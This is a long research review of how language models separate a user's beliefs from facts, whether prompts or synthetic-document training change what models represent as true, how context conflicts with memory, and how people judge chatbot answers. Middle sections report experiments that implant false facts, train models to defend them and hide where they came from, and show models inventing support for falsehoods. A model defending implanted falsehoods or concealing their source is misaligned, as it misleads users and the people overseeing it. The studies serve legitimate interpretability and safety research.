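A model can also check whether a belief is true when the user asked only whether they hold it. Suzgun and colleagues showed this with KaBLE, a benchmark published in 2025. An earlier preprint, *Belief in the Machine* (2024), lists its tasks, which include verifying facts and confirming what the user or a third person, such as James or Mary, believes. One task has the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes whether or not X is true. Yet even capable models answered "no" more often when X was false, failing to acknowledge that the user held the false belief.

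Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, repeated this task in August 2026 with ten open-weight models and 18 ways of expressing a belief. They measured how much more accurate the models were when X was true than when it was false. The average gap was 28 points for "I believe", 50 for "I vaguely remember", 49 for "I am certain", and −14 for "I seriously doubt". The negative gap makes sense if the models were judging the claim. A person who seriously doubts a true statement is mistaken, so a model that checks the facts is more likely to answer "No" when X is true.

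The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. For example, a user told Gemma 3 12B that they supposed the First Crusade set out to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. The question was only whether the user supposed this, but the model wrote that the rulers had been Muslim and answered no. About 43% of the reasoning that Nguyen and Salim sampled consisted mainly of fact-checking. When the claim was false, answers that followed such reasoning were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the other answers.

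To test whether fact-checking causes the errors, they added one sentence to the prompt. For false claims introduced with "believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain", average accuracy was

- 48.3% with no added instruction
- 37.2% when the instruction required fact-checking
- 56.8% when it said that fact-checking was optional
- 80.7% when it said that fact-checking was not the model's job

The models can therefore usually report a false belief once the prompt makes clear that this is the task. However, accuracy varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. For the plain "I believe" version, Gemma 3 27B answered correctly on 97% of the false claims, Llama 3.3 70B on 93%, and Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B on only 33%. Nguyen and Salim did not test any closed commercial models.

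### Keeping the belief and the fact apart

A sycophantic model repeats the user's belief when asked about the world, while a model that fails on KaBLE states the facts when asked what the user believes. Both questions have the same answer when the user is right, so a test can detect these failures only if it includes users who are mistaken.

A change that reduces one failure can increase the other. Models got worse at reporting false beliefs when instructed to fact-check and much better when instructed not to, but Nguyen and Salim warn that the instruction against fact-checking could also suppress corrections that users need. Rewarding a model during training for contradicting every false claim might well make it worse at reporting false beliefs too, but none of these experiments tested that directly.

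The conflict seems avoidable. Nguyen and Salim reduced how much attention Llama 3.1 8B paid to the claim while writing its answer. Its accuracy in confirming false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%, while its accuracy in judging the same kind of claim false fell only from 83% to 80%. The method did little for the other nine models. It might be more practical to train models on both kinds of question about the same false claims, so that neither always agreeing nor always correcting would earn a high score.

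For most users, sycophancy is the more serious problem. Few people ask a chatbot whether they believe something they have just said, and someone who did might welcome a correction. A false belief is harder to get rid of once a model appears to have confirmed it. But misreporting what someone believes matters when a model takes notes, summarises an interview or helps a teacher work out what a pupil has misunderstood, because a record that silently corrects people is inaccurate. A good answer often has to include both what the person said and what is true, as in "You said New York, but Rome is about one degree further north."

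## Does a prompt change what the model takes to be true, or only what it says?

Suppose a company instructs its chatbot that New York is further north than Rome, and the chatbot repeats this to a user. The false claim may have changed how the model represents the two cities, or only its answer. The difference matters to the user because a model that still represents the claim as false may well correct it when asked again, while one whose representation has changed is likely to defend it and base other answers on it.

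### Evidence, role-play and compliance

The model may treat the prompt as evidence. If so, its activations should change along with its answer, and so should its answers to related questions, such as which city has longer summer days. A model that weighed evidence well would also be harder to convince of a claim that contradicts a well-known fact. Suppose a document is nine times as likely to make a claim if the claim is true as if it is false. If the model gave the claim a 50% probability before reading the document, it should raise that to 90%, but if it started at 1%, it should rise only to about 8%.

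*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposes describing a chatbot as playing a character, so that people can use everyday words such as "deceive" without attributing to the network human traits it lacks. In the simple version of this account the chatbot plays one character, while in the more nuanced version it is a superposition of many possible characters. For example, a prompt with a false latitude might fit a confused tourist or a geographer in an imaginary world. If this account is right, the falsehood should spread to whatever the character would say, including invented details, and its effect should depend on how the prompt frames the conversation. The account does not settle whether the model's activations also mark the character's lines as fiction.

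The model may also comply with the prompt while its activations still represent the claim as false. If so, the model should return to the right answer when the user challenges the claim or asks for the model's own view. Which of these descriptions is correct could depend on the model or the prompt.

### Truth directions that shift during a conversation

Results from truth probes give the evidence description some support. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that a probe's output for a sentence depends on earlier sentences that support or contradict it. Their interventions suggest that the model uses truth directions when it draws conclusions from a premise. But sentences that should have made no difference often changed the probe's output too, so the models didn't use evidence as a careful reader would.

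Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B with general yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They then followed this quantity as a conversation went on:

margin = Σ_q [φ(q, right answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)]

Here φ is the probe's score for an answer to question q. A negative margin means the probe rates the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones.

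The margin became negative when the prompt announced an "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers. The probe may have learned only which answer the model was supposed to give, so Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day prompts to the probe's training data. The probe then had to find a direction that followed the facts with or without such a prompt. They next replayed two conversations that other systems or people had written. In one, an assistant discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, an assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin stayed positive for general questions but became negative for questions about each conversation's topic.

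This result is hard to explain as sensible updating, because an assistant's claim to be a god is not good evidence that it is one. The result fits role-play better, as does the much weaker effect of a science-fiction story that the prompt clearly presented as a story. If the model were simply complying, its activations should have kept marking the claims as false. However, the probe may have stopped measuring truth partway through. Lampinen and colleagues warn that a direction may change meaning during a conversation.

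### The Jacobian lens

A newer method reads words from the activations and needs no labelled true and false sentences. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the *Jacobian lens*. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. In this case, it records how much a tiny change in the activations at one layer would change the activations at the last layer. The researchers average these tables over many positions and a thousand prompts:

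J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

where h_ℓ,t stands for the activations at layer ℓ and position t. To read a set of activations, they compute

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm, W_U and softmax are the model's usual final steps for turning activations into token probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that these activations would, on average, make the model more likely to write, immediately or later. Averaging over many prompts separates this general tendency from the activations' effects in one particular text.

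Words in the list can affect the answer even if the model never writes them. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers prompted Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the lens partway through the layers. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

Gurnee and colleagues also instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play 40 characters, including a demon, a parent and a poet. At the token that marks the start of the assistant's reply, the words "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked near the top of the lens's output. They did not do so when the instructions identified the assistant as Claude. They never ranked highly in the base model, the version before post-training, when it read the same transcripts. The word "disclaimer" appeared in none of the transcripts,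 so the lens wasn't just repeating a word from the text.

Post-training therefore seems to add a signal that the coming reply is not what the assistant would normally say. This supports a combination of role-play and compliance, in which the model speaks as the character while its activations indicate that the reply is fiction. But the signal applies to the whole reply. A model playing a demon can still state the latitude of Rome correctly, and the experiment doesn't show that the activations distinguish the character's true sentences from its false ones.

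In another experiment, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's answer themselves. When they made it choose an option it had previously rejected, such as keeping food costs low over improving animal welfare, "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet the model still argued for the option in 88% of cases. When the opening contained an obvious factual error, such as the wrong capital city, words such as "false" appeared, and the model defended the error only 3% of the time. The model can therefore have an internal objection without stating it, but it usually did state it when the error was a simple factual one.

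The lens provides only limited evidence of what a model believes. It can show only concepts that have a single token, so a missing word is weaker evidence than a word that appears. Its list also doesn't show how the words relate to each other. If "false" appears next to "Rome", the reader has to work out which claim about Rome is supposed to be false. Some lists make no sense to the researchers.

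### False facts in the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used the lens to study prompts like the company's instructions about New York. They placed a false statement in a labelled field of the instructions to Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and asked questions that depended on the statement. For example, they might state in the field that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, then ask how old Apple is. They define the *belief rate* as the share of responses that act on the statement without naming the prompt as its source in either the answer or the written reasoning. When they say a model believes something, they mean only that it behaves as if it does.

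The ordinary model's belief rate was 0.09 on simple questions. In a related test with 80 statements, it acted on the false statement in 30% of responses, but most of those responses cited the prompt as the source. Only 8% of responses acted on the false statement without citing the prompt.

The model's activations also marked the statements as false. The researchers took the lens's top ten tokens at the end of the labelled field and counted how many meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken" in English or Chinese. Across the middle layers, the count averaged 0.534 for false statements and 0.007 for true ones. The compliance description fits this model well.

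Sutradhar and Roger then tried to train a model to treat any statement in the field as its own knowledge. They generated news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated a false statement as true, and trained the model to produce each document when given its statement. The belief rate on statements the model had never seen was 0.65 after training on 100 false statements and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of statements therefore added about 10 percentage points.

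The trained model also invented support for the falsehoods, as a character in a story might. A version based on another open model, OLMo-2-7B, received the statement about Apple and a question citing the company's real history in Cupertino, California. It replied that a 2006 rebranding had caused the confusion.

The signs of falsity in the lens almost disappeared. The trained Qwen model's count was 0.013 for false statements in the field and 0.010 for true ones. Training might have changed the activations so much that the old lens could no longer read them, so the researchers fitted a new lens to each trained model, but the result was the same.

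They also challenged the models twice, first saying that reliable sources contradicted the statement and then that authoritative references stated the opposite. The ordinary model asserted the falsehood at the start and still held to it at the end in 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the trained model. Further training that rewarded the model for acting on the statement without mentioning the prompt raised this to 55%.

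These results are good evidence that the training changed more than one sentence of output, but weaker evidence that the model came to represent the statements as true. Training also reduced the signs of falsity for statements outside the labelled field, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34, so it may have partly suppressed the model's reaction to falsehoods in its instructions. Before the reward stage, the lens count for a statement didn't predict whether the model would defend it. After that stage, the two had a moderate negative correlation (−0.37).

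Sutradhar and Roger point out that rewarding a model for not mentioning the prompt could teach it to leave out where a statement came from without changing how much it believes the statement, so the belief rate is harder to trust after the reward stage. The same program also wrote both the training and test statements, but the belief rate rose on false claims from two public datasets too, from about 0.16 to 0.6 as the number of training statements grew from 100 to 4,000.

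Model size is another reason for caution. Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model trained in the same way, mostly learned to follow the field. It acted on about 90% of the false statements but usually cited the prompt, so its belief rate stayed at or below 0.2. More capable models may also be better at detecting when a statement conflicts with what they learned in pretraining.

### Facts implanted by training

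In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared training a model directly on a false fact with prompting it. They implanted each fact in Llama 3.3 70B by training the model on about 40,000 generated documents, and they optimised the prompts to be as convincing as possible. One of the false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

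Both methods changed more than the models' direct answers. The models used the false temperature when they wrote code for a smart oven, and it affected their estimates of how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. If researchers had tested only such tasks, prompting would have seemed to change what the models took to be true about baking.

The prompted model often gave up the fact when it was told to answer according to what it actually believed, or when another model argued against the fact over four turns. The trained models mostly kept theirs under the same pressure, and longer reasoning did little to change that. A trained Qwen model recalled that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F. Training worked less well for facts that contradict basic science. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but identified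 it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Standard truth probes classified both prompted and trained falsehoods as true, and the facts these had replaced as false. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes on a smaller model, looking for one direction that separated implanted falsehoods from true statements on many subjects. These probes detected nearly all the falsehoods, except for the most plausible ones implanted by training, such as invented news from after the model's training data ended. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods they detected, because the generated documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages, and a probe could have detected that instead.

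The results from the standard probes seem to conflict with those from the lens, which showed signs of falsity in the ordinary Qwen model. Different models and much more persuasive prompts may explain this. A standard probe may also partly detect which answer the prompt supports, as the first opposite-day probe did.

Implanting one fact can also damage a model's ability to tell real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether names were "real or fictional" and measured the probability of the answer "real". The names included 24 real entities and 24 invented ones, such as the mineral orrenite and the Ondari River.

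| Model | Real entities | Invented entities | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Trained on one false fact | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Trained to accept facts in the prompt | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The middle row is an average over 25 models, each trained on a different fact. They still gave real entities a high probability of being real, but they gave invented ones an average of about one third. They did much better with famous fiction such as Hogwarts, where the difference was 0.925. The documents evidently taught these models something beyond the intended fact, perhaps that unfamiliar names in confidently written text usually refer to real things.

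### A small world described in the prompt

A prompt can also describe a system that the model has never encountered, such as the layout of a new building. The model has no earlier beliefs about that system, so researchers can test more directly whether it uses the description.

The *graph task* tests this. Researchers assign ordinary words to the squares of a hidden grid, so that the words' meanings give no clue to their positions. The prompt contains a random walk, a long list of words in which each word is next to the previous one on the grid. Suppose "city", "lamp" and "wing" run down one column. The walk may then contain "city lamp" and "lamp wing", but never "city wing". The prompt then gives a few examples of a rule, such as moving two squares down, and the model must apply the rule to a new word. For "city", the answer is "wing".

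As the walk gets longer, the activations for neighbouring words tend to become more similar. If h_i is the average of the activations for word i, researchers measure this with

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖² / Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖²

where A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and both sums run over all pairs. A lower E means that neighbours are closer together relative to the other words, so the activations reflect the grid better.

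*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, February 2026) found that four open models represented the grid but mostly failed to use it. On a 4-by-4 grid, the models applied the one-step and two-step rules correctly only about 40% of the time. Picking any neighbour seen in the walk would score about 33% on a one-step rule. When the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, some models scored above 75%, so understanding the rule wasn't the main difficulty.

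In a simpler test, the models reliably continued the walk with a valid neighbour when the walk was part of their own unfinished reply, but struggled when it was in the user's message. Their activations represented the grid about equally well in both cases.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two models from 2025 that reason at length before answering, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy also collapsed on grids. Gemini solved the task almost perfectly when given the coordinates. Lepori and colleagues couldn't inspect either model's activations.

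Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (September 2026) showed in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* that a better prompt can draw out this information. They put up to 32 worked examples before the question, each with its own walk, rule and answer. The examples assigned the words to different squares, so the model couldn't copy an answer from them. Accuracy still rose in nine models from seven families.

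Probes recovered which words were neighbours equally well with and without worked examples in the prompt, so the examples did not give the model a more accurate grid. But with the examples, the grid information lay in different directions in the activations, and the model relied on it more. Erasing this information reduced the probability of the right answer more than a random erasure of the same size, and the gap was larger with the examples. Matsutani and colleagues caution that shortcuts, such as eliminating unlikely words, also explain part of the improvement.

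This complicates the question about false facts, because a sentence in the prompt may change the activations without affecting the answer. The same information can start to affect the answer because of examples unrelated to its content.

### When a document contradicts memory

In everyday use, conflicts between a prompt and what the model learned in training often come from a supplied document. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested which source models follow, using 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each document was a single sentence that confidently stated a wrong answer, such as the wrong director. The table shows how often each model gave the document's answer.

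| Model | Document alone | After the model had answered: obscure subjects | After the model had answered: well-known subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

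When the models saw only the document and the question, all but Llama accepted wrong answers about well-known subjects almost as readily as about obscure ones. A model that weighed the document against its memory should have accepted fewer of them when the subject was well known. Four of the five models clearly showed this difference once they had answered the question themselves in an earlier turn. GPT-5.5 followed the document 84.0% of the time when its earlier answer appeared in the conversation as its own reply, but 98.2% of the time when it was only told what it had answered.

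The instruction had by far the largest effect. On a sample of 100 questions, the models nearly always gave the document's answer when told to rely only on the document. In the last column, the same questions and sentences came with an instruction to use the model's own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors. GPT-5.5 then almost never repeated the false answer. It could still use its stored answer after reading the document, so its agreement with the document in the first column is weak evidence of what it takes to be true.

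DeepSeek still followed the document 70.8% of the time, perhaps partly because it often didn't know the correct answer. Without a document, it answered only 39.6% of the 450 questions correctly. In conversations where it had already answered, it gave neither the document's answer nor its own about a quarter of the time, so its lower figures there aren't entirely due to it keeping its own answer.

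Real documents are longer and contain more clues about their reliability. Jeripity Venkata cites an older study in which models kept their trained answer 47% of the time when researchers swapped only a name in a passage. In another cited study, models followed fluently written false passages about 96% of the time. Details left in the passage that fit the original name might explain the gap, but the new experiment did not test this.

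Researchers know less about how the network settles such conflicts. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes work on attention heads, the parallel units that carry out a layer's attention step. Some heads seemed to promote answers from the document and others answers from the model's memory, but heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly. According to *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026), researchers can predict from a model's activations whether its answer will follow the document or its memory, and can change the outcome by altering those activations. These results don't show whether the unaltered model uses the same signals, so the paper tests that separately by exchanging activations between prompts.

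Whether a model should rely on its prompt or its memory depends on the task. A chatbot that answers questions about this year's voting deadlines should follow an official notice over its memory, while one that checks a pupil's essay should not adopt the essay's mistakes. *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflicts between the two did little harm on tasks that need hardly any knowledge but substantially lowered performance on those that need a lot. Conflicts can also affect grading. When a model marks answers against a supplied text, it may reject a correct one because its memory disagrees with the text.

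## Can users tell accurate answers from fabricated ones?

People usually ask a chatbot for the latitude of Rome because they don't know it, so they have nothing to compare the answer with. They can't tell the correct reply, "41.9 degrees north", from a wrong one like "38.4 degrees north", which would put Rome well south of New York. The wording doesn't help them, because both replies are fluent and include a decimal place.

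With other sources, people can often judge accuracy from indirect signs. A stranger giving directions may hesitate, a careless website may be full of spelling mistakes, and a friend has a record of being right or wrong. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025) surveys the strategies people use with familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge. Some of the usual signs fail with language models. A model rarely misspells anything, even when it invents a birthday, so its text can be nearly perfect in the ways any reader can check and still be false. Its record is also a poor guide, because a model that gets every European capital right may still make up the latitude of a village in Chad.

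Token probabilities and repeated samples can help predict a model's errors, but a person reading a single reply sees neither.

### Trusting the right amount and trusting the right answers

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, 60 correctly and 40 wrongly, and three people decide which answers to believe. These numbers are invented.

| Reader | Right answers believed (of 60) | Wrong answers believed (of 40) | Total believed | Share of believed answers that are right |
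|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 36 | 24 | 60 | 60% |
| Ben | 54 | 6 | 60 | 90% |
| Carla | 60 | 20 | 80 | 75% |

Ana believes exactly as many answers as are right, so her overall level of trust is exactly right, but she would have done just as well by picking 60 answers at random. Ben believes the same number and avoids most of the errors. Carla trusts the chatbot too much but still ends up with a better set of beliefs than Ana. Advising Ana to be more sceptical wouldn't help much. If she believed only 30 answers, chosen in the same way, about 18 would be right and 12 wrong, so 60% of the answers she believed would still be right.

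Ana has good calibration and no discrimination. For people who simply believe or disbelieve each answer, the AUROC (the chance that a right answer gets more trust than a wrong one, with ties counting half) is

AUROC = (1 + r − w)/2

where r is the share of right answers they believe and w the share of wrong ones. It is 0.5 for Ana, about 0.88 for Ben and 0.75 for Carla.

### How people judge a model's explanations

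In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured both properties in 301 people in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Most participants weren't experts in the subjects, and the researchers told them not to look anything up for the trivia questions.

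The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which participants never saw. For multiple-choice questions, confidence was the probability the model assigned to the option it chose, and for trivia it was P(True), the probability the model assigned to its answer being true.

Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations had an AUROC of 0.59 for GPT-3.5, 0.60 for PaLM 2 and 0.59 for GPT-4o mini. A reader who believed 79% of the right answers and 61% of the wrong ones would have an AUROC of 0.59, so these participants were only a little better than Ana. The models' own confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better, with AUROCs of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.78, but the explanations conveyed little of this information to readers.

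To measure calibration, Steyvers and colleagues sorted the estimates into bands and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy:

error = Σ_b (n_b/N) × |average confidence in band b − share correct in band b|

Here n_b is the number of estimates in band b and N is the total. If people estimate an 85% chance that each answer in a group is right, but only 55% are, that band has a gap of 30 points. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, the average gap was about 29 points. For the multiple-choice questions, the gap arose mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy.

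The choice of questions explains some of this overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone who had mostly asked chatbots easy questions would naturally expect more. It is harder to explain why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because a person who expects too much of every answer can still trust some more than others. The selection may have made people look worse in comparison with the models, though, since right and wrong answers are easier to separate by model confidence when the questions cover a wide range of it.

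In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while bare replies gave only the answer and the model's confidence in about nine words. People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than bare replies. But longer explanations didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare replies.

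This complicates the advice to let a model explain its answer when a question might be based on a rumour or a joke. A longer answer may be more accurate on such questions, but readers will also trust it more when it is wrong.

People did rate answers that began "I am not sure" as less likely to be correct than those that began "I am somewhat sure", so part of the problem is that the ordinary explanations expressed little doubt. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for this. People who compare answers during post-training tend to prefer long and detailed ones, which may teach models to write convincing explanations whether or not the answer is right. Or, once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it.

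Participants also couldn't rely much on their own knowledge. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. People who rated their own expertise in a subject above 50% were not reliably better at judging GPT-3.5's answers than the others (0.60 against 0.58). This is weak evidence about real experts, because expertise was self-rated and few participants had specialised knowledge.

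### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A reader who can't judge an answer can still decline to adopt it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants to test how often people do this. Everyone answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They could leave a question blank or write "I don't know".

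The researchers picked these details because online text rarely mentions them, so a language model would probably invent an answer. Step 3.5 Flash, the model they used, was almost always wrong, as they intended. If its answers had been right, following them would have been sensible, and nobody could have separated the effect of having an answer from the effect of having a right one. Stronger models did better. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on Monica's vehicle but often answered the other questions correctly.

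In the first experiment, people without AI withheld an answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could ask the model. The model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with answers it had generated earlier. The rates were then 44% and 3%. The other three experiments added financial incentives. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for withholding. The table gives shares of all questions.

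| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: asked for confidence | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2: asked for confidence | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3: payment rule shown at every question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3: payment rule shown at every question | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
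| 4: advice appeared automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4: advice appeared automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In experiment 3, without payment, the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 11% when people had the model's advice, and the share of wrong answers rose from about 40% to 87%. The advice must therefore have replaced some answers that people would otherwise have got right, as well as supplying answers where they had none. The results surprised Marcoccia and colleagues, because older research found that people usually give advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards the adviser's opinion.

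Payment helped somewhat. In experiment 2, people who could lose money asked for advice on 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 for those who couldn't, and they were right more often. Among participants with AI in experiments 3 and 4, those who were paid also said "I don't know" more often. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on how often people withheld an answer, but found no significant sign of this in any of the three experiments. Based on the shares in the table, a paid participant in experiment 3 would still have lost about 36 cents over six questions with AI, compared with about 3 cents without it and nothing if they had answered "I don't know" every time.

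The confidence ratings in experiment 2 help to explain why so few people did that. Without AI or payment, average confidence was 29.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, and 28% of the answers were right. If we read the scale as a percentage chance of being right, these people judged their own accuracy very well. With AI, confidence rose to 75.9 while accuracy fell to 10%. Among paid participants with AI, confidence was 73.5. When a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so most of these people acted reasonably given their misplaced confidence.

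It is less clear how unreasonable that confidence was. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation, because the tool was unreliable. But a participant whose own chatbot is usually right might not have suspected that these questions were chosen to make this one fail. The experiments are strong evidence that people readily accept a wrong answer when they have no sign that it is wrong, but they don't measure how often AI misleads people in everyday use, where most answers may be correct. The researchers say nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as much when the advice is usually good. Participants also had only 10 cents at stake on each question.

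### Medical advice and lost information

The researchers wrote the questions in these experiments, but people ordinarily write their own, and what they leave out can matter as much as how they judge the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole exchange with 1,298 people in the UK.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill at home, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever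 they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted sites such as the National Health Service website.

When researchers gave the models the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, on average. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. All groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

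Bean and colleagues then looked for where the information was lost. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, or about 69% on average. So roughly 26 percentage points were lost before the model mentioned a relevant condition, and at least another 34 between that mention and the participant's final answer.

Incomplete prompts account for part of the earlier loss. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information needed to identify the condition, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. The models also made errors. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was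 told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Another model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case.

The later loss has more to do with judgement. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the model's suggestions would have given about 34%, so people were only slightly better than chance at recognising the correct ones. This is close to what Steyvers and colleagues found with trivia and exam questions. Two users, asked to explain their choices, seemed to have judged the model as they would a person, and one said it had seemed "pretty confident". But another user apparently held back some information to test the model's suggestions against it, and several conversations recovered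 after the user steered the model away from a mistake.

Tests without people would have missed most of this. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the model named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the participants did. Its results on each scenario barely predicted how people would do on the same one.

The experiment took place between August and October 2024, and today's models are much more capable. A better model would presumably give fewer contradictory replies, and one that asked about symptoms as a doctor does might recover much of what users leave out. But more medical knowledge alone can't reveal a symptom the user hasn't mentioned. The participants were also reading about an illness rather than suffering from one. A real patient would be more worried and could notice things that a written scenario doesn't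 contain.

### Doubting, checking and relying

People who act on a chatbot's answer do not necessarily believe it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the evidence on chatbots that speak for an organisation, such as an airline's customer service bot or a hospital's medical assistant, and separates three things that most experiments do not distinguish. *Scepticism* means recognising that an answer may need checking, *verification* means checking it against another source, and *reliance* means letting it affect a decision. A traveller may doubt what the airline's bot says about refunds and book the ticket anyway, because the flight leaves in an hour. Another may check the answer against the wrong page and wrongly conclude that it is correct.

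Blanchard and colleagues classified 18 studies, some of them about other uses of AI. All 18 examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two scepticism. Studies of organisations' own chatbots in real settings were rare. So when an experiment finds that people acted on a false answer, we usually can't tell whether they never doubted it, doubted it and didn't check, or checked and missed the error. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that nobody has established whether organisations' own chatbots make people less careful than a search engine or their other usual sources would.

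This weakens the claim that people are credulous, but it doesn't improve their decisions. In one of the studies in the review, 77 people took a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip with a language model whose replies contained planted errors. Those who relied on it too much often pasted in whole paragraphs and didn't read the task properly at the start. Some of them hesitated over the false information and then accepted it. In another study, people choosing a car found an AI search tool more satisfying even when it led them to less accurate decisions, so users' satisfaction with a chatbot is a poor guide to whether it has misled them.

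Users may find it harder to recognise a false answer when a chatbot carries an organisation's name. A customer has little reason to think that one part of a company's website is less reliable than another. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from the chatbot on its website, although the correct information appeared elsewhere on the site.

### Experience, stakes and the freedom to check

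A single experimental session gives people little chance to learn where a model tends to fail, but regular users have more. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland. Among the 187 who used language models, 82% had heard of hallucinations and 68% said they had come across one. About half said this hadn't changed their trust, while 20% trusted the models slightly less and 31% much less. A few seem to have lost their trust when they saw the survey's example of a hallucination.

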